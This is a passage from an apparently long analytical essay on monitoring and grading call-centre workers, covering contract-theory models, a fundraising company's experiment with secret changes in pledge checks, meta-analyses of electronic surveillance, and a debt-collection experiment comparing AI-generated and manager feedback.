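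This happens because the employer can't fine anyone. When the evidence is poor, it has to offer generous bonuses, and workers keep part of them as a surplus. With clearer evidence, the employer can get the same effort for less money. So the claim that finer grading leaves workers no worse off applies only when the employer divides the same data more finely. An employer that starts processing every call is probably getting clearer evidence too, and in this model its workers would lose.

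### Why many employers stop at two grades

Many firms pay a base wage and one fixed bonus, even though they could use a finer scale. Two other models explain why this can be sensible.

*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) models an employer that buys evidence bit by bit, at a constant price, and can stop at any time. The cheapest plan is to keep buying until the evidence is either good enough or bad enough, which leaves two results and therefore two pay levels. This holds when workers are sufficiently risk-averse. For one common family of utility functions, their relative risk aversion has to exceed one-half. The square-root function in Li and Yang's example has a relative risk aversion of exactly one-half, so it is on the boundary.

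This is a fair description of a supervisor who plays recordings until she makes up her mind about someone. It fits less well when software processes every call, because the amount of evidence no longer depends on what the earlier calls contained. Georgiadis and Szentes note that if the employer had to fix the amount of observation in advance, each possible result would lead to a different wage.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, give a reason for coarse grading that does fit software. As the amount of data grows, an employer's costs can approach those of an employer that sees effort directly. A pass/fail bonus closes this gap as fast as the best possible contract, provided the pass mark is as lenient as it can be without making low effort worthwhile. Pay that rises in a straight line with the score closes it much more slowly.

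Leniency matters because denying the bonus to a worker who tries has different consequences from paying it to one who doesn't. Suppose a worker makes mistakes on 5% of calls when trying and 10% when not, and software checks 500 calls. If the employer pays the bonus for 33 mistakes or fewer, a worker who tries misses it about 5% of the time, and one who doesn't try gets it about 0.5% of the time. If the employer allows 40 mistakes, those chances become about 0.2% and 8%. The bonus then has to be worth about 3% more to the worker to keep the incentive as strong, but a worker who tries faces almost none of the earlier risk of missing it.

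In Li and Yang's example, only a third of hard-working workers get the bonus, because even the best record is still half as likely under low effort as under high effort. With hundreds of reliably scored calls, nearly everyone who works hard should get it. The scoring has to be reliable because Frick and colleagues assume that more data brings the employer steadily closer to the truth, and more calls don't remove a bias in the software, as the previous section explained.

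These models cover a single evaluation period. Li and Yang left open the question of long employment relationships, and later work suggests that few grades can be best there too. In *Midterm Review* (2026), an employer with a limit on how much it can pay sees a continuous measure of performance partway through a job. The best review design for the employer still has only four consequences. The worst is dismissal without payment, and among workers who stay, those with better reviews face an easier standard at the end.

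In a long relationship the employer may also change what it looks for. Dai, Wang and Yang (2020), in *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring*, considered an employer that can search for evidence of effort, to reward it, or for evidence of shirking, to punish it. The employer should look only for good evidence when the worker has little to gain from the rest of the contract, and mainly for bad evidence once that gain passes a threshold, presumably because the worker then has something to lose. A call centre would then search a new worker's recordings for good calls and a well-rewarded worker's recordings for faults.

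### Grading individuals or teams

An employer can also save on monitoring by grading workers jointly. If two workers each get one of two grades, there are four possible results, but a joint grade needs only two. Li and Yang show that a joint grade is cheaper if the monitoring cost depends on the number of categories and processing is expensive enough. The joint grade can take the form of a team bonus, paid to both workers or neither, or a tournament, in which one worker wins and the other loses.

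Economists had usually explained group pay by links between workers, such as shared tasks or shared luck. Li and Yang leave both out of their model, so the only advantage of evaluating workers as a group is that it requires less information.

That advantage has to be large. In the square-root example with c² at $10, separate two-grade evaluations cost $270 a month in expected pay for each worker. The best team bonus that treats both workers alike costs about $569 each, because a worker can try hard and still lose the bonus through a colleague's bad luck. The employer would choose the team bonus only if grading the workers separately cost about $600 a month more for the pair. These figures, too, are calculated from the example and do not appear in the paper.

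Workers do better under the team bonus, which gives each of them an expected utility of 4c, equivalent to a guaranteed $160, compared with $90 under individual grading. If cheap software leads an employer to switch from team to individual bonuses, the workers in this example are worse off, although a finer individual scale would not hurt them. The model also leaves out stress, which was lower among workers with team-based variable pay in Doellgast and O'Brady's American survey.

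Other theory complicates the choice between the two. In *Monitoring Teams*, the employer chooses which workers to evaluate jointly and what bonus each gets if the group performs well. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026) studies individual ratings that take colleagues' performance into account and affect later job offers. When luck affects all workers alike, ratings should rely more on comparison with colleagues. For example, if a billing error brings a whole centre a week of furious callers, everyone's raw scores fall, but comparisons within the team still give some indication of effort. The employer in this model prefers confidential ratings, where each outside employer sees only its own candidate's rating, while workers prefer public ones.

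### The cashier who must scan and be warm

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for an easily measured task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. Call centres have this problem because a computer can measure handle time exactly but not patience.

Li and Yang instead ask where an employer should spend a limited monitoring budget. Their example is a cashier who has to scan items quickly and be warm to customers. The till records scanning, and customers give feedback on warmth. The rating should depend most on the task the cashier is most tempted to neglect.

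They then simulate more precise scanning data while keeping two grades. The cashier becomes more afraid to neglect scanning and less afraid to be cold to customers. The employer should therefore move resources from scanner data to customer feedback.

This suggests that a call centre that already watches handle time closely should put its effort into judging whether the worker solved the problem. The advice comes from a simulation with one set of numbers, and Li and Yang propose testing it by randomly varying the quality of scanner data between similar stores. Following it also requires usable data on the neglected task. If the software measures warmth by counting how often a worker says "sorry", giving that measure more weight will lead workers to apologise more, but not necessarily to be warmer.

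### What the model takes for granted

The employer in the model knows how likely each record is under high and low effort. A real employer doesn't, because it can't observe effort. It could estimate these likelihoods by comparing records from before and after a change in bonuses, but that requires an experiment and a lot of time. The points on a typical evaluation form come from managers' opinions instead.

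The model also assumes that all records come from the same kind of worker, so the slow but thorough man whom BT "managed out" would count as someone who wasn't trying. If workers differ in ability, or if the software understands some accents better than others, the same z-value means different things for different people.

Li and Yang's model also leaves out gaming. Its worker can change the record only by trying harder, whereas call-centre workers can learn which phrases the software scores highly. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models a related problem, in which sellers can push up their own ratings and get a bonus for the top one. As the bonus rises from 0 to 4 in its numerical example, the share of sellers with the top rating rises from about 16% to 66%, and the value of the information in the ratings falls by roughly 30%. With a very large bonus, buyers learn almost nothing from a top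 rating.

A finer scale has mixed effects on the temptation to cheat. In the worked example, moving from two grades to four raises the top payment from 81c² to 110.25c², which makes a perfect record more attractive to fake. But it also shrinks the largest step between neighbouring grades from 81c² to 61.25c², so a small amount of cheating, or a small error by the software, changes pay by less.

Finally, workers in the model care only about pay and effort, so they take no pride in helping a customer and don't mind being watched. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) reports evidence from China that more monitoring improved the quality of work but also made more workers quit, while higher pay led workers to stay and work more hours. In an appendix, Li and Yang drop the rule that pay can't go below zero and require instead that the job be at least as good as the worker's alternatives.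 The best grades are still unbroken ranges of z, but workers in this version still don't mind being monitored. If workers do dislike monitoring, the employer has to pay them more or replace those who leave, and either could easily cost more than the $20 a month that a third grade saves.

### Evidence from firms and platforms

The most relevant evidence on firms comes from management surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, which Li and Yang cite in support. Bloom and Van Reenen asked whether a company sorted employees into grades, such as red, amber, green and blue lights, or rewarded them for seniority. Manufacturers with better access to information technology used finer grades, and group evaluation was most common where it was lacking. Both patterns match the model, but they don't show that easier information processing caused either, because a well-run company may both buy computers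 and grade its staff carefully. Li and Yang acknowledge that the role of technology in the findings on group evaluation still needs to be established.

Stronger evidence on the number of grades comes from a home-repair platform where customers graded the workers. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) examines the platform's switch from five stars to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Before the switch, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for the same jobs, according to ScienceBlog's *Star Ratings Cost Non-White Workers 9¢ on the Dollar*. Afterwards, the racial gap in top ratings almost disappeared, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management.

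The five-star scale had provided little information, since 85% of customers were already giving five stars, according to Rice Business. The other grades mainly let customers take off a star for reasons that might have nothing to do with the repair. In Li and Yang's model, an extra grade always adds information about effort because the employer designs it to, but on the platform it also let customers' prejudices affect the ratings.

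How much a modest bias matters under pass/fail grading depends on how close workers are to the pass mark. Most repair workers did work far above the point at which a customer would give a thumbs-down, so a slight prejudice rarely changed the result. In the previous section's example, the pass/fail bonus made a modest bias much more costly for Beth because the bonus started at 80% and the software's bias put her just below that. With a pass mark of 70% and 500 scored calls, both she and Anna would get the bonus nearly every month.

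A lenient pass mark can therefore protect workers from small biases as well as bad luck, as long as workers who don't try still fall below it. The platform's results may not carry over to call centres. Ravanera, who wrote a research brief on the study, lists in-person workplaces among the settings that still need research, and software that grades transcripts differs even more from a customer giving a star rating.

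## Experiments on call monitoring before software did the listening

The models in the previous section assume that workers respond to the chance that their employer will notice what they do. An American telephone fundraising company tested this assumption on its own staff in 1994, and Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues analysed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002).

### Fake pledges at a fundraising company

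The company's workers phoned people to ask for donations to non-profit organisations. They earned a base salary plus a bonus that depended on the number of pledges. The donations took weeks or months to arrive, and the computer system couldn't match them to the workers who had made the calls. The company therefore based the bonus on the pledges workers reported, and workers could report pledges that nobody had made.

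To discourage this, head office rang back some of the supposed donors. It called a pledge suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. Each week it told workers which pledges had failed and deducted them from the bonus. It seldom did more, because honest workers also had donors who changed their minds. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few checks the company could manage with.

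Over the previous year the company had cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 10%. In June 1994 it went back to 25% at four of its 16 sites without workers or their supervisors knowing, and told workers there about only some of the pledges that failed. It randomly assigned each of the four sites a different rate of 10%, 5%, 2% or 0%, and reported about as many failures as checks at that rate would have found. The company could therefore see cheating that workers thought had gone unnoticed.

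Workers could first notice a difference when they got their results at the end of a week. The table shows what the checks found in the weeks before and after that, for the 156 workers who had filled in a survey.

| Share of pledges that workers saw checked | Workers | Suspicious pledges, week before | Suspicious pledges, week after | Workers with more than the week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |
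| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |

Suspicious pledges rose by half at the 0% site, where checking seemed to have stopped, and went from 90 to 93 at the other three sites combined. At the 0% site, 41% of workers had more suspicious pledges than before, but so did a third of workers at the site where nothing had changed, so a good part of the 41% must be ordinary variation. The 0% site also started with over twice as many suspicious pledges per worker as any other site.

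Site records covering the whole experiment and the 60 weeks before it give steadier estimates. Normally there were about two suspicious pledges for every 100 that the company verified. When workers saw no checks, there were about three more per 100 than under 25% checking. At the same four sites, visible rates of 2%, 5% and 10% each added less than one per 100, so checking 2% of pledges deterred nearly as much cheating as checking 10%.

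Nagin and colleagues explain how workers could notice so quickly that the checks had stopped. By their rough calculation, a worker who faked four pledges a week under 10% checking would have a 25% chance of a week with no suspicious pledges reported. The chance of three such workers all having a clean week was only 1.6% (0.25³), so if they compared notes and found that they had, they could guess that nobody was checking.

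### Who took the chance, and what they gained

Most workers did not cheat much even when they could. In an average week the median worker had virtually no suspicious pledges, while the worst 5% had several each. Workers with one suspicious pledge in the week of the survey earned about $41 a month more (around 5% of average monthly pay) than those with none, after adjusting for age, usual hours and other differences. This is a correlation, and someone who makes more calls per hour will earn more bonus and also have more pledges that look suspicious by chance.

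The researchers also estimate that each suspicious pledge that went unreported led to about 0.7 or 0.8 more from the same worker the next week. They used the randomly assigned rates to separate this effect from the habits of regular cheats. Pledges that failed only because the donor changed their mind showed no such pattern in the first weeks, which suggests that the extra suspicious pledges were mostly deliberate.

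The results differed with workers' opinions of the company. The survey had asked whether it cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among workers with an above-average opinion, each unreported suspicious pledge was associated with 0.89 suspicious pledges the following week, compared with 1.60 among the rest. The experiment did not assign these opinions at random, so fair treatment may not be the cause of the difference. People who already cheated may have found it convenient to think badly of their employer.

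Workers who thought they would struggle to find an equally good job reacted more strongly to getting away with a suspicious pledge than workers who thought they could easily move. Economists often assume what Nagin and colleagues call the "rational cheater", who cheats whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Under that assumption, workers with poor job prospects should be the most careful, because they have the most to lose. The researchers suggest, with little direct evidence, that some of these workers also had trouble resisting temptation.

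Monitoring could also backfire by weakening workers' own wish to behave well if they take it as a sign of distrust. Economists call this effect crowding out. The experiment found no sign that cheating fell when checks became rarer, but it was poorly suited to detecting the effect. The company reduced the visible checks in secret, so workers had no reason to see the reduction as a gesture of trust. Workers were also unlikely to develop strong loyalty in this job, because turnover was high, wages were close to what they could earn elsewhere and they had only one short conversation with each donor.

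The bonus itself had created much of the temptation. In a later experiment with more than 80 workers making fundraising calls, *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* compared a fixed wage with pay that depended on doing better than colleagues. The competitive pay raised productivity but caused considerable cheating and sabotage. An employer that needs a lot of monitoring may therefore have a problem with its pay scheme.

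### Assessing calls more often

Most call monitoring checks whether workers are clear, accurate and polite. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) examined this kind of monitoring in two studies. The first used three months of records from an American financial firm's call centre. Assessors at an outside company listened to 4,207 randomly selected calls by 248 workers and scored each from 0 to 100 on 20 items, such as opening the call properly and sounding enthusiastic. Workers received their results soon afterwards.

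Workers were assessed every 4.35 days on average. Each extra day between assessments was associated with a score 0.04 points lower, after adjusting for the worker's previous score and the customer's mood. Bhave calculates that assessing workers monthly instead of daily would be associated with a drop of 1.2 points. Scores averaged 82 and varied little, so that drop is 22% of a standard deviation. Most gaps were shorter than ten days, so the monthly figure extrapolates beyond most of the data.

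This result is also a correlation, and it was not statistically significant without the adjustments. A long gap may also mean that the worker was on holiday or ill and came back a little rusty. Even if assessment improved the scores, the study can't separate the worry of being heard from the benefit of recent feedback.

The second study asked 24 supervisors at two other call centres how often they electronically monitored each of 204 workers. Supervisors gave higher performance ratings to workers they monitored more, with a correlation of 0.18. They also reported that these workers helped more beyond their job description, but not that they wasted less time. However, the same supervisor supplied both the monitoring figure and the ratings for each worker, and scores from a separate quality department had almost no correlation with monitoring (0.05).

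Supervisors may listen more to workers who are doing badly, which would hide any benefit of monitoring. Bhave therefore used instrumental variables, a method that looks only at differences in monitoring that come from an outside source. The sources were the supervisor's years of service, general willingness to trust people, and opinion of how useful and easy to use the monitoring system was. In this analysis, one more point on a five-point scale of monitoring went with a score from the quality department that was about three points higher out of 100.

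The method works only if those traits affect workers' performance through monitoring alone. That is hard to believe, since an experienced supervisor probably also trains people better. The data narrowly passed a standard test of the assumption. Bhave acknowledges that a randomised experiment would have been better.

### Averages from dozens of studies

Two papers pool the wider research on electronic monitoring, which includes call recording, computer tracking and cameras. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The table gives average correlations with monitoring, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship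 and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |

The first performance figure covers only the core tasks of a job. Ravid and colleagues found 0.05 on a broader measure that includes learning and helping coworkers, with an interval that includes zero. This analysis was preliminary, and in the larger version they later published, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. So the best estimate of the average effect on performance is close to zero.

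The evidence on stress is more consistent. If half of a group of workers were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, and 0.19 would mean about 61%. The effect is small for one person on one day, but call-centre staff may be monitored for years. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation with stress of 0.16 in the samples they pooled from real workplaces and zero in those from laboratories. Monitoring may not have raised stress in the laboratory because participants had no job to lose. In one experiment, for example, they were students who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

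Siegel and colleagues also found more stress when the monitoring system gave workers feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02). But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may have little to do with feedback. This makes it weak evidence that software that comments on every call adds to stress. An earlier meta-analysis (Carroll, 2006) found that monitoring used for feedback was positively linked to performance.

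Monitored workers also misbehaved slightly more, for example by loafing online (a correlation of 0.09). Siegel and colleagues suggest that people who feel distrusted retaliate. This is the closest the pooled evidence comes to showing crowding out. But ten of the 11 samples came from outside the laboratory, so the correlation may arise because employers with a misconduct problem install more monitoring.

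### How gains can disappear in the average

Monitoring may still affect performance in some settings, even though the average correlation is −0.01. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, they would be above 0.1 in about one setting in seven and below −0.1 in nearly one in five.

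Task complexity explains some of this variation. According to Bhave's review of earlier experiments, people generally did better under monitoring when the task was simple and worse when it was complex. Monitoring may therefore improve how workers deliver a compulsory greeting but worsen how they handle a complicated complaint. Workers also infer from monitoring what their employer values. In a 1988 study that Bhave describes, 80% of monitored workers thought output mattered most in their evaluation, while 85% of unmonitored workers at the same firm thought quality did.

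A study's findings also depend on what it counts as performance. At the fundraising company, effective checks would reduce reported pledges because fewer would be fake. A researcher who counted reported pledges would conclude that monitoring had made workers less productive.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within one workplace. In an invented example, a quarter of workers slack off when nobody checks and do 10% more under monitoring, while the other three-quarters resent it and do 3% less. Total output rises by only 0.25% (0.25 × 10% − 0.75 × 3%). In the fundraising experiment, a minority of workers did account for most of the response.

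The stated purpose of monitoring might also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring correlated positively with task performance when employers did it for administrative or safety reasons (0.20) and slightly negatively when they gave no reason (−0.05). Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences between purposes.

### From a few calls to every call

People did the checking in all the call-centre studies here. The results suggest that going from no checks to some matters more than going from some to many. If Bhave's correlation were causal and held as the gap between checks shrank to zero, scoring every call instead of one every 4.35 days would raise the average score by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

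Fraud could be an exception. When the fundraising company checked 10% of pledges, a worker kept the bonus on nine out of ten fake ones, though at some risk of dismissal. If the company checked every pledge, the worker would keep none of those bonuses. Software is well suited to this check because a transcript usually shows whether a donor agreed to give money. It is less suited to judging warmth, and workers may not respond to frequent feedback that they think is wrong. None of these studies tested feedback from software, but the debt-collection experiment in the next section did.

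The experiments also reveal little about how stress changes as monitoring becomes constant, since most compare monitored people with unmonitored ones. Jeske and Santuzzi (2015), in *Monitoring what and how*, surveyed 190 students with jobs and found that close monitoring, including phone recording, was associated with lower job satisfaction and less attachment to the employer. Bhave warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* that "excessively high levels" of monitoring may harm performance because workers care about fairness and autonomy. His data couldn't test this, because the supervisors in his second study listened to an average of 3.7 calls per worker a month.

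## AI feedback in a debt-collection call centre

A lender in Asia has tested whether workers do better when software rather than a manager comments on their calls. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) analysed the results in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, and call the company Omega Corp to keep it anonymous. Omega had over 12 million customers, who borrowed on average $2,000 over 12 months, mainly to buy things such as phones, televisions and furniture. Its call-centre workers rang borrowers whose payments were more than 15 days late.

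### Two sources and two labels

Omega chose 265 full-time workers who were still on probation. On average they were 20 years old and had been at the company for about three months, and few had worked in a call centre before. For a month, each made 100 calls a day to a randomly assigned list of late payers. They had to call in list order, so they couldn't pick out the easy cases.

Five of each worker's calls were assessed every day. For about half the workers, one of six experienced managers from the quality control department listened to the calls. For the rest, speech analytics software transcribed the calls, converted the words into numbers that reflect similarity of meaning, and measured how far the worker's wording was from examples of best practice. It then listed the mistakes and suggested better wording for each. The software was trained on recorded collection calls and managers' feedback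 from similar firms.

The software could have processed all 100 calls, but Omega limited it to five so that it had no more material than the managers. The experiment therefore compares the quality of the feedback and can't show what happens when software scores every call.

Workers received a daily email that quoted passages from the previous day's calls, with the mistakes highlighted and alternative wording underneath. Typical mistakes were giving vague information, using an unsuitable method of persuasion and insulting the customer. The opening of the email attributed the feedback to either a manager or the AI feedback system in the quality control department. Omega randomised this label separately from the real source, so about half the workers received a false one. The managers didn't know which label their feedback would carry, so they had no reason to vary their effort according to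 the label.

This design separates two effects that usually occur together. The deployment effect is the change in performance when software instead of a manager produces the feedback. The disclosure effect is the change when workers are told that software produced it, whether or not that is true.

### What the workers collected

The table shows how much the average worker in each group collected per day, in local currency. Seven units were worth about one US dollar.

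| Real source | Source named in the email | Workers | Month before | Experiment month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | 64 | 9,401 | 11,212 | +19.3% |
| Software | Manager | 69 | 9,565 | 11,882 | +24.2% |
| Manager | Software | 66 | 9,614 | 9,994 | +4.0% |
| Manager | Manager | 66 | 9,579 | 10,489 | +9.5% |

The two groups that got feedback from software collected 12.9% more than the two that got it from managers (the deployment effect). The two groups told by Omega that their feedback came from software, whether or not it did, collected 5.4% less than the other two (the disclosure effect).

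An employer that doesn't want to lie to its staff can choose only the first or last row of the table. Workers who knew that software was assessing them each collected 6.9% more a day than workers who knew that managers were (11,212 against 10,489), a difference of about $103. The first group had started slightly lower, so the gap in improvement was larger, at 8.6%. Using the software secretly would have brought in another 670 a day per worker, so openness cost Omega roughly half of the possible gain.

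The gain from AI feedback shrank but did not disappear when employees didn't think a human wrote it. Popular accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, People Managing People's *The Performance Feedback Paradox* claims that AI feedback "only worked if employees think a human wrote it".

The paper is inconsistent about whether these sums are daily or monthly. Some passages describe them as what a worker collected during the month, but the notes to the summary table define them as daily averages, and the size of the loans supports the daily reading. A $2,000 loan repaid over 12 months has instalments of about $167 before interest, so the average of $1,360 before the experiment equals about eight instalments. That is believable for a day of 100 calls but not for a whole month. The same table has a row of much smaller figures labelled "job performance", which are actually increases over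 the previous month.

### Why the software's feedback helped

The software found about 24 mistakes in each day's five calls, and the managers found about 11. The software offered 1.9 suggestions per mistake, compared with 1.2 from managers. A worker whose feedback came from the software therefore received around 46 suggestions a day instead of 13.

Tong and colleagues use these counts as their measure of quality, but feedback with more criticism isn't necessarily better. In Omega's pilot test, the software had an error rate of under 1%, making it far more accurate than the systems in the Dialpad study. But identifying departures from a standard script is easier than many of the tasks on a typical evaluation form. The best evidence that the extra suggestions were useful is that workers who received them collected more money.

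Workers also seem to have learned from the emails. Tong and colleagues counted the mistakes from the first week that no longer appeared in the fourth, and found 14 to 18 per worker with feedback from software and five or six with feedback from managers. This comparison is biased towards the software, because a source that finds more mistakes at the start can record more corrections later. A better test would have had the same independent listeners grade calls from all four groups.

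Each manager also assessed about 110 calls a day, their normal workload, which in an eight-hour day leaves just over four minutes per call to listen and write. The software had no such limit, which may partly explain why it did better. An employer could presumably get better feedback from managers by assigning each one fewer workers, but it would have to pay for more managers.

### Trust and the fear of replacement

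After the experiment, a survey asked workers how much they trusted the quality of the feedback and how likely AI was to replace them. The AI label lowered trust by 0.8 points and raised the perceived risk of replacement by 2.5 points. Tong and colleagues conclude that workers had a psychological bias, because they distrusted feedback that was objectively better.

The paper's regressions suggest the bias was mild. Feedback that actually came from software raised trust by 4.7 points, however it was labelled, while the label reduced trust by only about a sixth as much. So workers recognised the better feedback when they read it.

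The fear of replacement was stronger, and it's harder to dismiss as bias. Tong and colleagues point out that Omega was using the software to help workers, not to replace them. But they call the workers' concern valid, and mention a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing staff with AI. Recorded calls with corrections are useful for training an AI agent to make the calls itself, and lenders have since tested such agents.

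Workers who trusted the feedback less or feared replacement more also learned less and collected less. Nobody randomised trust or fear, so these links may not be causal. Another possible explanation is that people try harder when they believe a person has listened to them, and the label removed that motive.

### Praise, criticism and pay from a machine

Later experiments support the idea that a label alone can change how people react. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, but they were given different accounts of how their supervisor had produced it. On a seven-point scale, willingness to correct the mistake averaged 6.0 when the text was described as the supervisor's own work and 4.4 when it was described as written by AI and sent unchanged. The average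 was 5.6 when the text was described as written by the supervisor and polished with AI, which was not significantly different from the 6.0 for the supervisor's own work.

People's general anxiety about AI explained little of this. They may have objected less to the technology than to a boss who didn't take the trouble to write to them. Omega's workers had less reason to feel snubbed, since their feedback came from an unnamed manager or a system in another department. Marót and colleagues warn that reactions to an imagined review probably overstate the effect in a real workplace.

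Other studies find that criticism can work better when it comes from a machine. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, adapted their first scenario from the Omega experiment and asked 128 people to imagine that they were call-centre sales workers. The same criticism motivated them more when it came from AI than when it came from a manager. In a second experiment, AI criticism worked better only for objective tasks, while a manager's worked better for subjective ones. Debt collection involves both, because the money collected is easy to count but how best to persuade someone is a matter of judgement.

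Hein, Cecil and Lermer (2024), in *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace*, found that AI feedback was less motivating overall than a manager's, but in the first of their two studies the difference appeared only for praise. One explanation is that people value a manager's praise because it shows that somebody noticed their work. The emails at Omega contained only corrections, so the experiment there can't show how workers would have reacted to praise from software.

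In *Shame or Anger?* (2026), people who imagined being criticised by a leader reported more shame, and those who imagined being criticised by AI reported more anger. A survey at nine Chinese companies linked shame to efforts to improve and anger to avoiding difficult tasks. An angry call-centre worker might therefore stick to the safest script instead of trying to solve an awkward problem.

When software sets pay, workers may accept less money than they would from a human manager. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average and an AI manager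 that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, but the AI-managed players' motivation and sense of fairness were not clearly lower. Dong and colleagues worry that employers could use AI to cut pay without provoking protest.

Players may also have put up with the rule-based AI because a mediocre grade from a machine was easier to tolerate than a humiliating one. It rated 88% of performances as intermediate, which is how 61% of players had rated themselves. It gave the bottom grade less often than human managers did (11% against 23%), and saved money by almost never giving the top one. When a second AI manager gave the bottom grade 47% of the time, both motivation and perceived fairness dropped. Players also could not compare results with each other, whereas colleagues in a call centre can usually find out what others earn.

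### Should employers tell workers?

Tong and colleagues support transparency but argue that a duty to disclose, on its own, creates a "deadweight loss" that leaves everyone worse off, because workers become anxious and learn less.

This underestimates what workers gain from knowing. Someone who knows that software marked a call can look for errors software tends to make, such as a misheard phrase, and ask a person to check the result. They can also decide that the job has no future and look for another. These benefits would not show up in a month of collection figures. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Omega had to deceive workers for only 30 days, under a policy that forbade them to discuss their feedback, and the experiment did not measure how they would react if they found out. Some countries also legally require employers to inform workers, as a later section explains.

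Tong and colleagues' most concrete proposal is to give experienced workers feedback from software and new workers feedback from managers. They base this on the finding that the AI label lowered daily collections by 766 among workers with less than two months at Omega and by 826 among those with two or three months, but had no statistically significant effect among those with four or more. They attribute the difference to longer-serving workers having more contacts in the company and feeling safer. In Fox School of Business' *Can AI feedback improve employee performance* (2021), co-author Xueming Luo adds that newcomers don't want every mistake pointed out. But that can't explain the effect of the label, which did not change how many mistakes the emails listed.

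The evidence on tenure is thin. Nobody in the experiment had been at Omega for more than seven months. Tenure averaged 3.2 months with a standard deviation of 1.3, so at most about 50 people, and probably far fewer, had been there for six months or more. A real disclosure effect could easily go undetected in a group that small. Workers who last six months in a high-turnover job may also differ from those who leave, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

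Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't justify the remedy. Feedback from software raised daily collections by about 1,400 on average, more than the label reduced them for even the newest workers. Unless the software helped newcomers much less than others, they would still do better with feedback labelled as AI than with a manager's. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, found that workers with short tenure gained more when an AI tool guided training at a financial services company. Newcomers have the most to learn, so they could lose a lot if the better feedback is withheld from them.

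A more promising remedy is for managers to pass on the software's findings. *From Overwhelmed to Empowered* (Jia) describes a later randomised experiment in which workers who received AI feedback through their managers did better than workers whose managers trained them without AI. The benefit was larger when the manager had good relationships with staff. *A new dynamic duo?* (Skacan, 2024) reports that AI combined with a manager who had weak people skills worked about as well as AI alone. This arrangement is honest only if managers say where the analysis came from. Otherwise workers may wrongly believe that a manager assessed their calls, as Omega's second group did.

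### How far the result reaches

The workers at Omega were between 18 and 22 and still learning the job, so they had much room to improve. Experienced workers may benefit less or do worse. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* reports a large randomised experiment in which an AI supervisor made the lowest-ranked sales workers more productive and the highest-ranked less productive. An employer that extended Omega's system to its best collectors could lose some of the productivity it gained from the trainees.

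The stakes were also lower than in many call centres, because the managers who gave feedback had no say over promotion or dismissal. The human resources department made those decisions. If 24 mistakes a day went into a worker's disciplinary file, the worker would have good reason to dispute them instead of learning from them. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for AI coaching than for AI-based bonuses or warnings.

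The test also covered only one month at one firm. Over a longer period, workers might get used to AI feedback, as Tong and colleagues suggest, or tire of dozens of corrections a day. Only six managers took part, so the size of the deployment effect depends partly on how good those six were.

Finally, the figures are surprisingly regular, which makes their apparent precision less credible than the direction of the results. Judging by the standard errors in the paper, workers in the same group improved by almost the same amount. The standard deviation of their gains was between about 66 and 260 a day, or 0.7% to 2.7% of what they had been collecting before. Luck alone should produce more variation than that. A worker who collects eight instalments a day collects roughly 200 instalments a month, and a total of that size would typically vary by about 7% by chance. Smaller and more frequent payments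 would reduce the discrepancy but probably not remove it. Omega may have adjusted or smoothed the figures, but outsiders can't check because a confidentiality agreement prevents Tong and colleagues from releasing the full data.

### Who gains when workers collect more

Omega gains from collecting 7% more, but for society this is mostly a transfer from borrowers to a lender, and the experiment did not track what happened to the borrowers. Someone who had forgotten an instalment may be glad of a reminder that saves them a late fee. Lower losses could also let a lender charge other customers less. But a borrower who pays Omega by skipping the rent or taking out another loan may end up worse off, and some of the money Omega collects may otherwise have gone to another creditor.

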